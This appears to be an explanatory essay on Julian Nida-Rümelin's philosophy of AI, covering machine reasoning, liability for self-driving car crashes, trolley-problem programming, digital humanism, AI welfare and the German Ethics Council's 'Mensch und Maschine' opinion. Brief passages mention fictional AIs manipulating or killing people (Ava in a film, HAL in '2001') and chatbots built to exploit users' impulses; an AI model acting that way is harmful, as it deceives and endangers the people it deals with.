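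The fourth premise's claim about computers is sound. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld point out that neural networks are no exception, because they develop their rules through algorithms. The claim about natural science is more doubtful. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer could reproduce. If he is right, reasoning could be non-algorithmic and still be part of nature. Nida-Rümelin is agnostic about Penrose's theory, but he is convinced that the world as a whole does not work like a machine. This conviction undermines his own case against naturalism, because non-algorithmic reasoning would fit well into such a world.

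He also argues that if people were as deterministic as Turing machines, one could in principle foresee everything they would come to believe, and none of their ideas would be genuinely new. But Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can predict what a deterministic program will eventually do, and often one has to run the program to find out.

### What a machine proof changes

In 1996 a computer program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem from the 1930s about whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". William McCune, who wrote the program, published the proof in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* (1997). The proof does not contradict Church's or Gödel's theorems, because a single proof, however difficult, is not a general procedure. But it shows that those theorems do not rule out algorithms finding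 proofs that specialists have failed to find for decades.

Nida-Rümelin can reply that a computer prints a proof without being moved by reasons, because it has no beliefs to change. A mathematician who understands the same proof comes to believe the conjecture because of it, gives up any beliefs that conflict with it and can defend a step if a colleague objects.

The reply is serious, but it gives up non-computability as what separates people from machines, since the difference he describes would remain even if every human proof came from an algorithm. The reply also cannot save his rejection of "weak AI", which he defines as the thesis that computers could in principle simulate all human thought and decision. Simulation concerns only what a system produces, and EQP produced a proof.

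He would also have to explain what being moved by reasons requires beyond dropping a line of argument when it fails, since a proof-finding program does that too. His arguments from normativity and objectivity do not help here, because they are about what reasons are. If reasons are neither physical nor mental, how a brain responds to them is as puzzling as how a computer might.

### From reasons to robots

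Nida-Rümelin's main early work on machines dates from the time of RoboLaw, an EU research project on the regulation of robotics that ran from 2012 to 2014. According to the announcement of a volume on responsibility (RoboLaw 2014), the Munich group started from the assumption that the idea of responsibility stays the same while science and technology change the circumstances in which people apply it.

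In his chapter for that volume, *On the concept of responsibility* (2014), Nida-Rümelin argued that people are responsible for whatever reasons guide or ought to guide. This includes all their actions, beliefs and emotional attitudes, but not consequences as such. Someone who acts is responsible for the probabilities of the various outcomes, and has no further responsibility for the one that occurs. If two drivers speed down the same street and a child runs out in front of only one of them, both took the same risk and bear the same responsibility.

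In *Technological progress and responsibility*, another chapter of the volume, Mukerji used this account to argue that new technology tends to increase people's responsibility and never reduces it. A new device gives them a new option, and they owe reasons for taking it or leaving it, on top of the reasons they owed before. This is less convincing for the passenger in a self-driving car, who once made many decisions at the wheel and now makes none, than for someone deciding whether to buy the car, for whom the argument is convincing. Mukerji could answer that the passenger was free to drive instead, but this works only while ordinary cars remain available.

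"Agency, Technology and Responsibility", a 2014 article in *Politica & Società*, dealt with machines themselves. Mukerji cites it as a critique of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had argued that a computer like HAL, which kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, could conceivably be an agent and bear responsibility. On Nida-Rümelin's account, this would be possible only if HAL acted for reasons. Whether a machine can be to blame therefore depends on the earlier dispute about reasoning. If it cannot, a human has to answer for what it does.

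### Who pays for a crash

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), Alexander Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who worked together at LMU, applied this to self-driving cars. They assumed that such cars would cause fewer and less severe accidents than average drivers, and considered only manufacturers and users, not the car, as candidates for responsibility.

Full liability might deter manufacturers from developing self-driving cars. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin thought this would be a moral loss if the cars saved lives, so they favoured limiting liability, but not for a company that knowingly sells a dangerous design because fixing it is expensive. The philosopher Patrick Lin had raised a difficulty. If self-driving cars cut annual road deaths in the United States from 32,000 to 16,000, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived,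 which looks like trading some people's lives for others'.

Their answer relies on the same view of risk as Nida-Rümelin's chapter on responsibility. On this view, whether a measure is in someone's interest depends on the probabilities at the time of the decision. A traveller who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than going by boat has chosen prudently, even if the plane crashes. Seat belts and glued-in windscreens occasionally kill people, yet they are in the interest of everyone who uses a car. The answer holds only if self-driving cars do not raise the risk for some identifiable group, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin admit that such a group would be a major problem. They do not say how large the increase in risk would have to be. If any increase were enough, a slightly greater risk to a small group could rule out a measure that saved thousands.

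Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin then asked whether users should have a duty to watch the road and intervene. They argued that such a duty may save lives while the technology is immature, but becomes indefensible later because few people could stay alert for accidents so rare. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, and self-driving cars would have fewer. They regarded it as a form of defamation for the state to blame a user for a death that no ordinary person could have prevented, because the blame would be false.

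Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue against another possibility, making each user pay for the crashes of their own car, because a user whose car crashes has done nothing that other users have not done and has merely been unlucky. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks luck can matter morally once a driver is at fault, so that a careless driver who kills a child deserves far more blame than one who does not. They reply that every driver knowingly puts others at some risk, so none is entirely without fault. If the slightest fault were enough, even the most careful driver would deserve heavy blame for an unlucky death, which Nagel does not accept.

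They concluded that all users should share the costs, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because every user takes part in a risky practice. This compensates victims fairly, but often nobody will be to blame for a particular death.

### One death or five

*Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* ("Self-Driving Cars and Trolley Problems"; Hevelke, 2016) is about what a car should do when it can no longer avoid injuring someone. The publisher's entry lists only Hevelke, but other scholars cite it as a 2015 paper by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. In the classic trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The paper examines a program that weighs potential victims against each other to minimise the number and severity of injuries. The difficulties it discusses include the use of victims as mere means and added risk for particular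 groups.

The reasoning about risk in the liability paper suggests a defence of such a program. Suppose an unavoidable accident involves six people, one on one side of the road and five on the other, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Each person's risk of death is 1/6 if cars always spare the five and 5/6 if they always spare the one. Before they know where they will be standing, all six therefore have a self-interested reason to prefer the first rule. A consequentialist would choose the same rule because it minimises deaths, but the argument from individual risk does not weigh one person's loss against another's gain. It is closer to structural rationality, since it appeals to a practice that everyone involved can accept.

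The defence depends on everyone having equal odds of being the one on their own. If a person's chance of being that one is q, their risk of death is q when cars spare the five and 1 − q when cars spare the one, so sparing the five is worse for anyone whose q is above one-half. Suppose one of the six is a motorcyclist who nearly always rides alone and has a q of 0.8, while the others have a q of 0.04 each. Compared with sparing the one, sparing the five cuts the others' risk from 0.96 to 0.04 but raises the motorcyclist's from 0.2 to 0.8. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had insisted that benefits to others, however large, cannot justify violating a person's fundamental rights, so they could not defend the rule here by pointing to the five who gain.

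Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld are stricter. They hold that nobody may compare one human life with another, and they reject any calculation that weighs a life against 17 injuries or considers the victims' life expectancy. They also object to minimising injuries on practical grounds. If six people carelessly step into the road, a car programmed to minimise injuries might swerve into a pedestrian on the pavement who has done nothing wrong. And if cars are programmed to hit the best-protected vehicle, people have a reason to buy less safe ones.

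Neither practical objection applies to the case with equal odds, where nobody is at fault or better protected, but the ban on comparing lives rules out the defence even there. A program for unavoidable accidents selects its victims and a safer car does not, but this does not clearly reconcile the ban with the liability paper, because with equal odds the programmer selects only a position, without knowing who will occupy it. The difference also affects how strongly each work supports self-driving cars. In 2014 Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin saw a powerful moral reason to promote them if they would save lives, while Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think assistance systems for human drivers could provide all the safety benefits.

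A German ethics commission took a position between the two in 2017. It forbade offsetting victims against each other but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be defensible. Its rules, published by the transport ministry (BMVI), also prohibit any distinction by age, sex or physical condition, and bar people who help to create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who had no part in it.

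## Digital humanism and the advisory offices since 2017

Nida-Rümelin began advising on digital technology in 2017, as spokesman for culture at the Zentrum Digitalisierung.Bayern (ZD.B), a Bavarian state centre that brought research and business together. He held that role until 2020. In 2018 he also joined the board of directors of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), which belongs to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities. That year he published *Digitaler Humanismus* with his wife, the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld. The book won Austria's Bruno Kreisky prize as the best political book of 2018.

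Weidenfeld's field shaped the book, which often approaches a philosophical question through a film. The chapter on emotions discusses a film in which the robot Ava, who has learned facial expressions from the world's phone cameras, persuades a young programmer that she loves him and then leaves him locked in a house to starve. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use the story to ask whether she ever felt anything or only imitated feeling. *Was kann und darf Künstliche Intelligenz?* ("What Can and May Artificial Intelligence Do?"; Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld, 2023) updated the book and added chapters on ChatGPT and the metaverse.

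### Authors of their own lives

Digital humanism starts from an older idea of what people are. In *What is digital humanism*, an article for bidt from about 2024, Nida-Rümelin wrote that humanists of every period trust people's ability to reason. He holds that people gain authorship of their own lives by acting on reasons, and that digital technology should strengthen this authorship. He told bidt in a 2023 interview that it also needs political support, including good education and a welfare state.

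Nida-Rümelin warns against two mistakes. One is animism, treating lifeless things as if they had souls. People do this when they suppose that ChatGPT understands their questions and wishes them well. The other is thinking of people as digital machines. If they were, he argues, they would never really deliberate, and nobody could be responsible for anything. The two mistakes support each other, because anyone who thinks a computer reasons merely by computing will easily conclude that human reasoning is computation too.

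Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld direct much of their criticism at what they call Silicon Valley ideology. They say it begins with the humanist wish to improve human life and ends in transhumanism, the hope of overcoming the human condition through technology. More recently, in the abstract of a keynote on digital humanism that lists works from 2025, Nida-Rümelin described a libertarian belief in a global market merging with a Nietzschean vision of the superhuman. This describes some technologists fairly, but many transhumanists want longer lives and better memories so that people can do more of what they have reason to do, which sounds much like extending authorship. His objection is stronger against those who would welcome the replacement of human beings.

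Nida-Rümelin recommends using technology to improve living conditions and protect ecosystems. He also wants Europe to find a third way between the American model, which in his view serves the market, and the Chinese one, which serves state control.

Nida-Rümelin calls himself the originator of the term "digital humanism". He had used it in talks for years before the book, but the historian Milad Doueihi had also used the phrase in the title of *Pour un humanisme numérique*, published in 2011. Computer scientists around Hannes Werthner at the Vienna University of Technology launched a separate initiative, the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, in 2019. Its demands include that humans should continue to make decisions that could affect human rights, and that governments should act against technology monopolies. People can sign it without holding any view about whether machines could think.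 The two groups have since worked together. According to the workbook *Digitalisierung und wir*, Werthner and Nida-Rümelin were among the seven editors of the 2024 textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism*.

### Simulation and thought

Nida-Rümelin defines strong AI as the view that computer processes and human thought do not differ in kind. Besides the argument from non-computability, he relies against this view on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle that he retells at length in *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*. Someone who knows only English sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The person follows the rules to identify symbols purely by shape and hand back certain ones in response to others. To a native speaker outside, the replies seem fluent. Yet the person understands none of the Chinese, and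 a computer running a program is in the same position.

Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, usually answer that the person is only one part of the system, and that no single neuron understands Chinese either. Searle replied that a person who memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics say that the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the person running it does not. Both this idea and a person who could memorise such a program are strange, and intuitions about such an unusual case are weak evidence.

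Nida-Rümelin adds that, unlike a speaker of Chinese, the Chinese room does not use words to refer to things, pursue aims by speaking or form expectations from what others say. These are good criteria for understanding a language, but a functionalist can accept all of them. A robot with cameras, goals and a model of its surroundings would have states that play at least some of these roles, and Nida-Rümelin would need a further reason to deny that they are real aims and expectations.

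He finds one in Searle's later argument that physics describes the electrical states of a computer, but no symbols, rules or algorithms. People read those into the machine, so by itself it does not even process symbols, let alone understand them. The philosopher David Chalmers has answered that whether a machine runs a given program is an objective matter. It does so only if its states follow one another as the program requires and would still do so with different inputs. Searle's argument might also rule out understanding in brains, because a physical description of a brain contains no meanings or reasons either. Nida-Rümelin accepts that such a description lacks them and concludes that physics leaves something out, so he cannot assume that a physical description of a computer is complete.

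His arguments about feelings have a similar gap. He notes that someone at the dentist can be in pain while keeping still, and that an imaginary "super-Spartan" can suffer agony without ever showing it. He concludes that pain is not a pattern of behaviour, and that a voice assistant that sounds disappointed need not be disappointed. This refutes behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than behaviour, but it doesn't refute functionalism. The super-Spartan example comes from Hilary Putnam, a founder of functionalism, who held at the time that a state is pain because of its role inside the person. That role includes causing a wish to be rid of the pain, and the super-Spartan has that wish.

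Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's remaining argument appeals to ordinary life. They say that even small children perceive other people as having minds, that nobody can seriously doubt that other people do, and that mammals resemble people closely enough to justify extending the belief to them. Computers, they argue, do not, and even people who deny any difference between brains and computers throw their old computers away without grief. The point about resemblance has some force. A whimpering dog shares much of its nervous system and evolutionary history with people, whereas a chatbot's expressions of pain are poor evidence of pain because it learned to produce them from human writing. But the way people treat their computers shows only what they believe about them, and people have often been wrong about whose suffering counts.

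### The paradox of the AI-friendly critic

Nida-Rümelin published a chapter in 2025 whose title translates as "Digital Humanism, or the Paradox of the AI-Friendly Anti-AI Position". An argument in his book with Weidenfeld probably explains the paradox. If software were conscious, they wrote, people would have to regulate its use strictly and at once, and grant it fundamental rights. If it were also a person, nobody could manipulate it for their own ends, because Kant's ethics forbids treating a rational being merely as a means. People who believe machines have minds would therefore have to give up most of what AI is useful for, while those who deny it can use AI freely.

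The argument shows that anyone who thinks today's systems are persons and rents them out by the hour is inconsistent. It doesn't establish whether they are persons, since an inconvenient conclusion can still be true. The step from consciousness to human rights is also too quick. A conscious machine might have the status Nida-Rümelin gives animals, with moral claims but no human dignity. People would then have to avoid making it suffer, but might still be allowed to switch it off.

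Researchers on AI welfare, who study whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, work in this middle ground. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously" (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, without claiming that any already were. They asked companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for signs of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Because a chatbot's statements about itself are unreliable, researchers also examine a system's internal workings and compare them with scientific theories of consciousness.

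Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld answer that nothing suggests that even the most complex software is conscious. They also think that falsely attributing consciousness to it is dangerous, because human rights depend on a shared understanding of what is special about people, and they fear that filling the world with supposed equals would destroy that understanding. They advise against making robots as human-like as possible, and a welfare researcher who wants to avoid confusion in both directions has reason to agree.

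Nida-Rümelin refuses to trade one person's fundamental rights for others' benefit, though, and this principle gives him less freedom to discount uncertainty about AI systems' rights than he takes. If there were a serious chance that a system had such rights, its usefulness could not simply outweigh the risk of wronging it. He can avoid this conclusion only by holding that the chance is negligible, and he bases that claim on the arguments about simulation and ordinary practice.

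His case against machine dignity is firmer. With Weidenfeld, he applies to machines the criterion he used for embryos in 2001, again following Margalit. They argue that software lacks dignity because it has no self-respect that anyone could injure and cannot reflect on its life. This leaves open whether a future system that had both capacities would have dignity.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage. Arguments about consciousness do not rule this out, because companies are legal persons without being conscious. Nida-Rümelin's better objection is that manufacturers and users could evade responsibility by citing a machine's supposed autonomy, although they chose to build or use it.

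### Can AI improve moral judgement?

In an extract from his book *Ethische Intelligenz*, printed in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in January, the Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel (2026) compared philosophers who try to set permanent limits to AI with people uttering desperate incantations. Gabriel did not name Nida-Rümelin, who is one of these philosophers.

Gabriel argues that people use language to express feelings as well as to exchange information. Their choice of words, their mistakes and their questions show what they feel, often without their noticing. Chatbots find patterns in these, and Gabriel concludes that they "know" people better than any therapist does. He says ethics begins when people learn to express their feelings, because only then can they tell which impulses to follow and which to restrain. A system that helps them do this can improve them morally, so he thinks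 people can and should develop such systems.

Nida-Rümelin could accept much of this. Gabriel puts "know" in quotation marks and concedes that AI has no part in the bodily side of human relationships and only simulates the way people mirror each other's emotions. A diary can also help someone see that they are angry without understanding anger. Gabriel's argument is weaker where it moves from predicting people to improving them. A system that predicts people's impulses well can just as easily exploit them, as Gabriel suggests when he describes chatbots that keep people talking.

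Nida-Rümelin and Gabriel clearly disagree about who should decide. For Nida-Rümelin, a decision ends the weighing of reasons, and no higher principle can do the weighing for the person. A chatbot might point out a consideration someone had missed, but that person would still have to judge how much it matters. According to the headline of Bos's *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant Was an Imbecile"), a June 2026 newspaper report on a debate at the phil.Cologne festival, Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. If that is his view, it goes well beyond the January extract and directly contradicts digital humanism. Headlines exaggerate, however, and in *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, Frank's interview with him for the same newspaper, Gabriel also discussed where the limits of the technology should lie.

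Klaus Staudacher, who works with Nida-Rümelin at bidt, goes further and denies that machines decide anything. He says a spam filter has not decided that an email is spam, because programming and training have already fixed the criteria. That reason seems insufficient, since a judge also applies criteria that others have fixed and still decides the case. Unlike the filter, the judge can ask whether the criteria are good and can answer for the verdict.

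### Ethics in software teams

At bidt, Nida-Rümelin and the computer scientist Alexander Pretschner led a project on ethical deliberation in agile processes (EDAP). Agile teams build software in short cycles, often of a few weeks, and review the result after each one. In the project, philosophers, economists and computer scientists worked on how such teams could deal with moral questions while developing a product.

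Nida-Rümelin co-wrote its best-known paper, "Ethics in the Software Development Process" (2021), with first author Jan Gogoll and four others. They examined the codes of conduct that companies and professional bodies write for software engineers, and found that these codes could barely guide development. The codes list values such as privacy, fairness and transparency, but contain too little detail on what each value requires in a given product or what to do when values conflict. Engineers may then pick the values that suit what they already wanted to do, or stop caring about the code. Some go by gut feeling, or use the code only afterwards to justify a finished product.

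Suppose a team is designing an app that alerts relatives when an elderly person falls. A camera would detect more falls than a motion sensor, but it would also record the person getting dressed. A code that endorses both safety and privacy does not help the team choose. Gogoll, Nida-Rümelin and their colleagues proposed that the team should deliberate instead:

1. The team finds out where the product raises moral questions, whom it affects and which values are at stake.
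2. It weighs the conflicting values and gives reasons for ranking one above another in this case.
3. It looks for a technical design that puts the result into practice, and checks whether the design really does so.

In the example, the team might choose the sensor because it decides that the users' privacy at home matters more than detecting the last few falls. It might also find a camera that sends only an outline of the body. Since an agile team revisits its product in every cycle, it can correct the decision once people start using the app.

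The proposal reflects Nida-Rümelin's long-standing distrust of ethical recipes. A team can choose between a camera and a sensor, but it usually cannot refuse a business model that depends on selling the data. The paper partly acknowledges this limit by separating the engineers' responsibility from wider questions of business ethics. According to Nida-Rümelin, the results have attracted great interest from businesses, but this does not yet show that teams that deliberate build better software than teams that follow a code.

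### The Ethics Council and *Mensch und Maschine*

Nida-Rümelin joined the German Ethics Council in April 2020 and was one of its three vice-chairs until 2024. The Council listed him as a press contact on subjects including digitisation and the ethics of risk. In October 2020 the president of the German parliament, Wolfgang Schäuble, asked the Council for an opinion on the relationship between people and machines. The Council published the opinion, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Human and Machine"), in March 2023.

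The Council's test for delegating a task to a machine was whether doing so extends or diminishes human authorship and the conditions for responsible action. The Council had to apply the test to everyone affected, since a system that gives officials more options may leave applicants with fewer. The effect can also change over time. A program that helps a doctor find tumours extends what she can do today, but if she stops practising the skill, she may later be unable to notice the program's mistakes.

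The Council applied the test to four fields. In medicine, it supported AI for well-defined tasks such as diagnosis but opposed using it to replace doctors completely. In schools, it recommended choosing technology by how much it helps pupils develop. Its members disagreed about software that monitors attention or emotions in class. In public communication, it wanted stronger rules for online platforms and a European alternative run in the public interest. In public administration, it wanted safeguards against officials following a program's recommendation without thinking, and explanations for the people a decision affects.

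The test is very close to Nida-Rümelin's definition of digital humanism and uses the same word, "authorship". In his article for bidt, he cites the opinion in a footnote to the question of how to strengthen authorship and responsibility, so he evidently regards it as work on his own theme. But the opinion is a collective text, and the philosopher Judith Simon chaired the working group that prepared it. He probably influenced its vocabulary, but there is no good evidence about which recommendations he proposed or opposed.

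The Council could also reach practical conclusions without deciding what a mind is. Even if a program could one day understand a patient, a hospital would still have to consider what its doctors would lose by relying on it.

### Superintelligence, regulation and chatbots

Nida-Rümelin has said much less about catastrophic risks from AI. In the 2018 book, he and Weidenfeld mention the warnings of Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that machines could surpass humanity and turn against it. They say digital humanism differs from such "apocalyptics" in trusting human reason. None of the titles he listed between 2018 and 2025 mentions superintelligence or human extinction, and he appears not to have published a detailed view on either since.

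Trust in human reason is a weak answer to people who worry about these risks, because they do not need to believe that a machine could be conscious or act for reasons in Nida-Rümelin's sense. A system that searches effectively for ways to reach a badly chosen goal could do great harm without understanding anything, just as a virus can. If he is right that software could not simulate all human thinking, some scenarios would be excluded, but a machine could be dangerous without matching people at everything. His work on risk, including the 2021 book *Die Realität des Risikos* ("The Reality of Risk"), would be a more promising starting point for a reply.

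He has also said little in detail about regulating the most capable AI models. In his keynote abstract, he insists that only humans can be responsible and that they must design technology humanely, which is more a general principle for legislators than a specific proposal.

In 2023 Nida-Rümelin called ChatGPT a "plagiarism machine" that understands nothing and takes its information from sources. This was misleading even then, because a language model can write a sentence or a program that appears in none of its training data. By April 2025 his advice was more practical. According to bidt's *Julian Nida-Rümelin in Bayern 2 discussion on dealing with digital transformation*, he told listeners to weigh chatbots' answers critically and to compare different models' answers for hints about what is right or wrong. Comparing models does catch some errors, but models trained on similar data can share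 the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't prove an answer is right. He added that people should not come to feel increasingly redundant.

### Posts in late 2026

Nida-Rümelin gave up his chair at LMU in 2020 and is now an emeritus professor. *Philosopher, thought leader, former Minister of State*, a bidt press release on his seventieth birthday in December 2024, gives 2021 as the start of his work as founding director of a humanist university in Berlin. The German Ethics Council lists him as rector of the Humanistic University Berlin from 2022. He most likely prepared the new institution first and became its rector a year later.

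The keynote abstract, from 2025 at the earliest, lists him as rector in Berlin and as a director of bidt. There is no sign that he has left either post, so he probably still holds both in late 2026. His position at the Parmenides Foundation, a research organisation near Munich that studies thinking, is less certain. The foundation's website lists the biography *Prof. Dr. Dr. h.c. Julian Nida-Rümelin, Staatsminister a.D* under "executive director", but the text is undated and does not mention that role.
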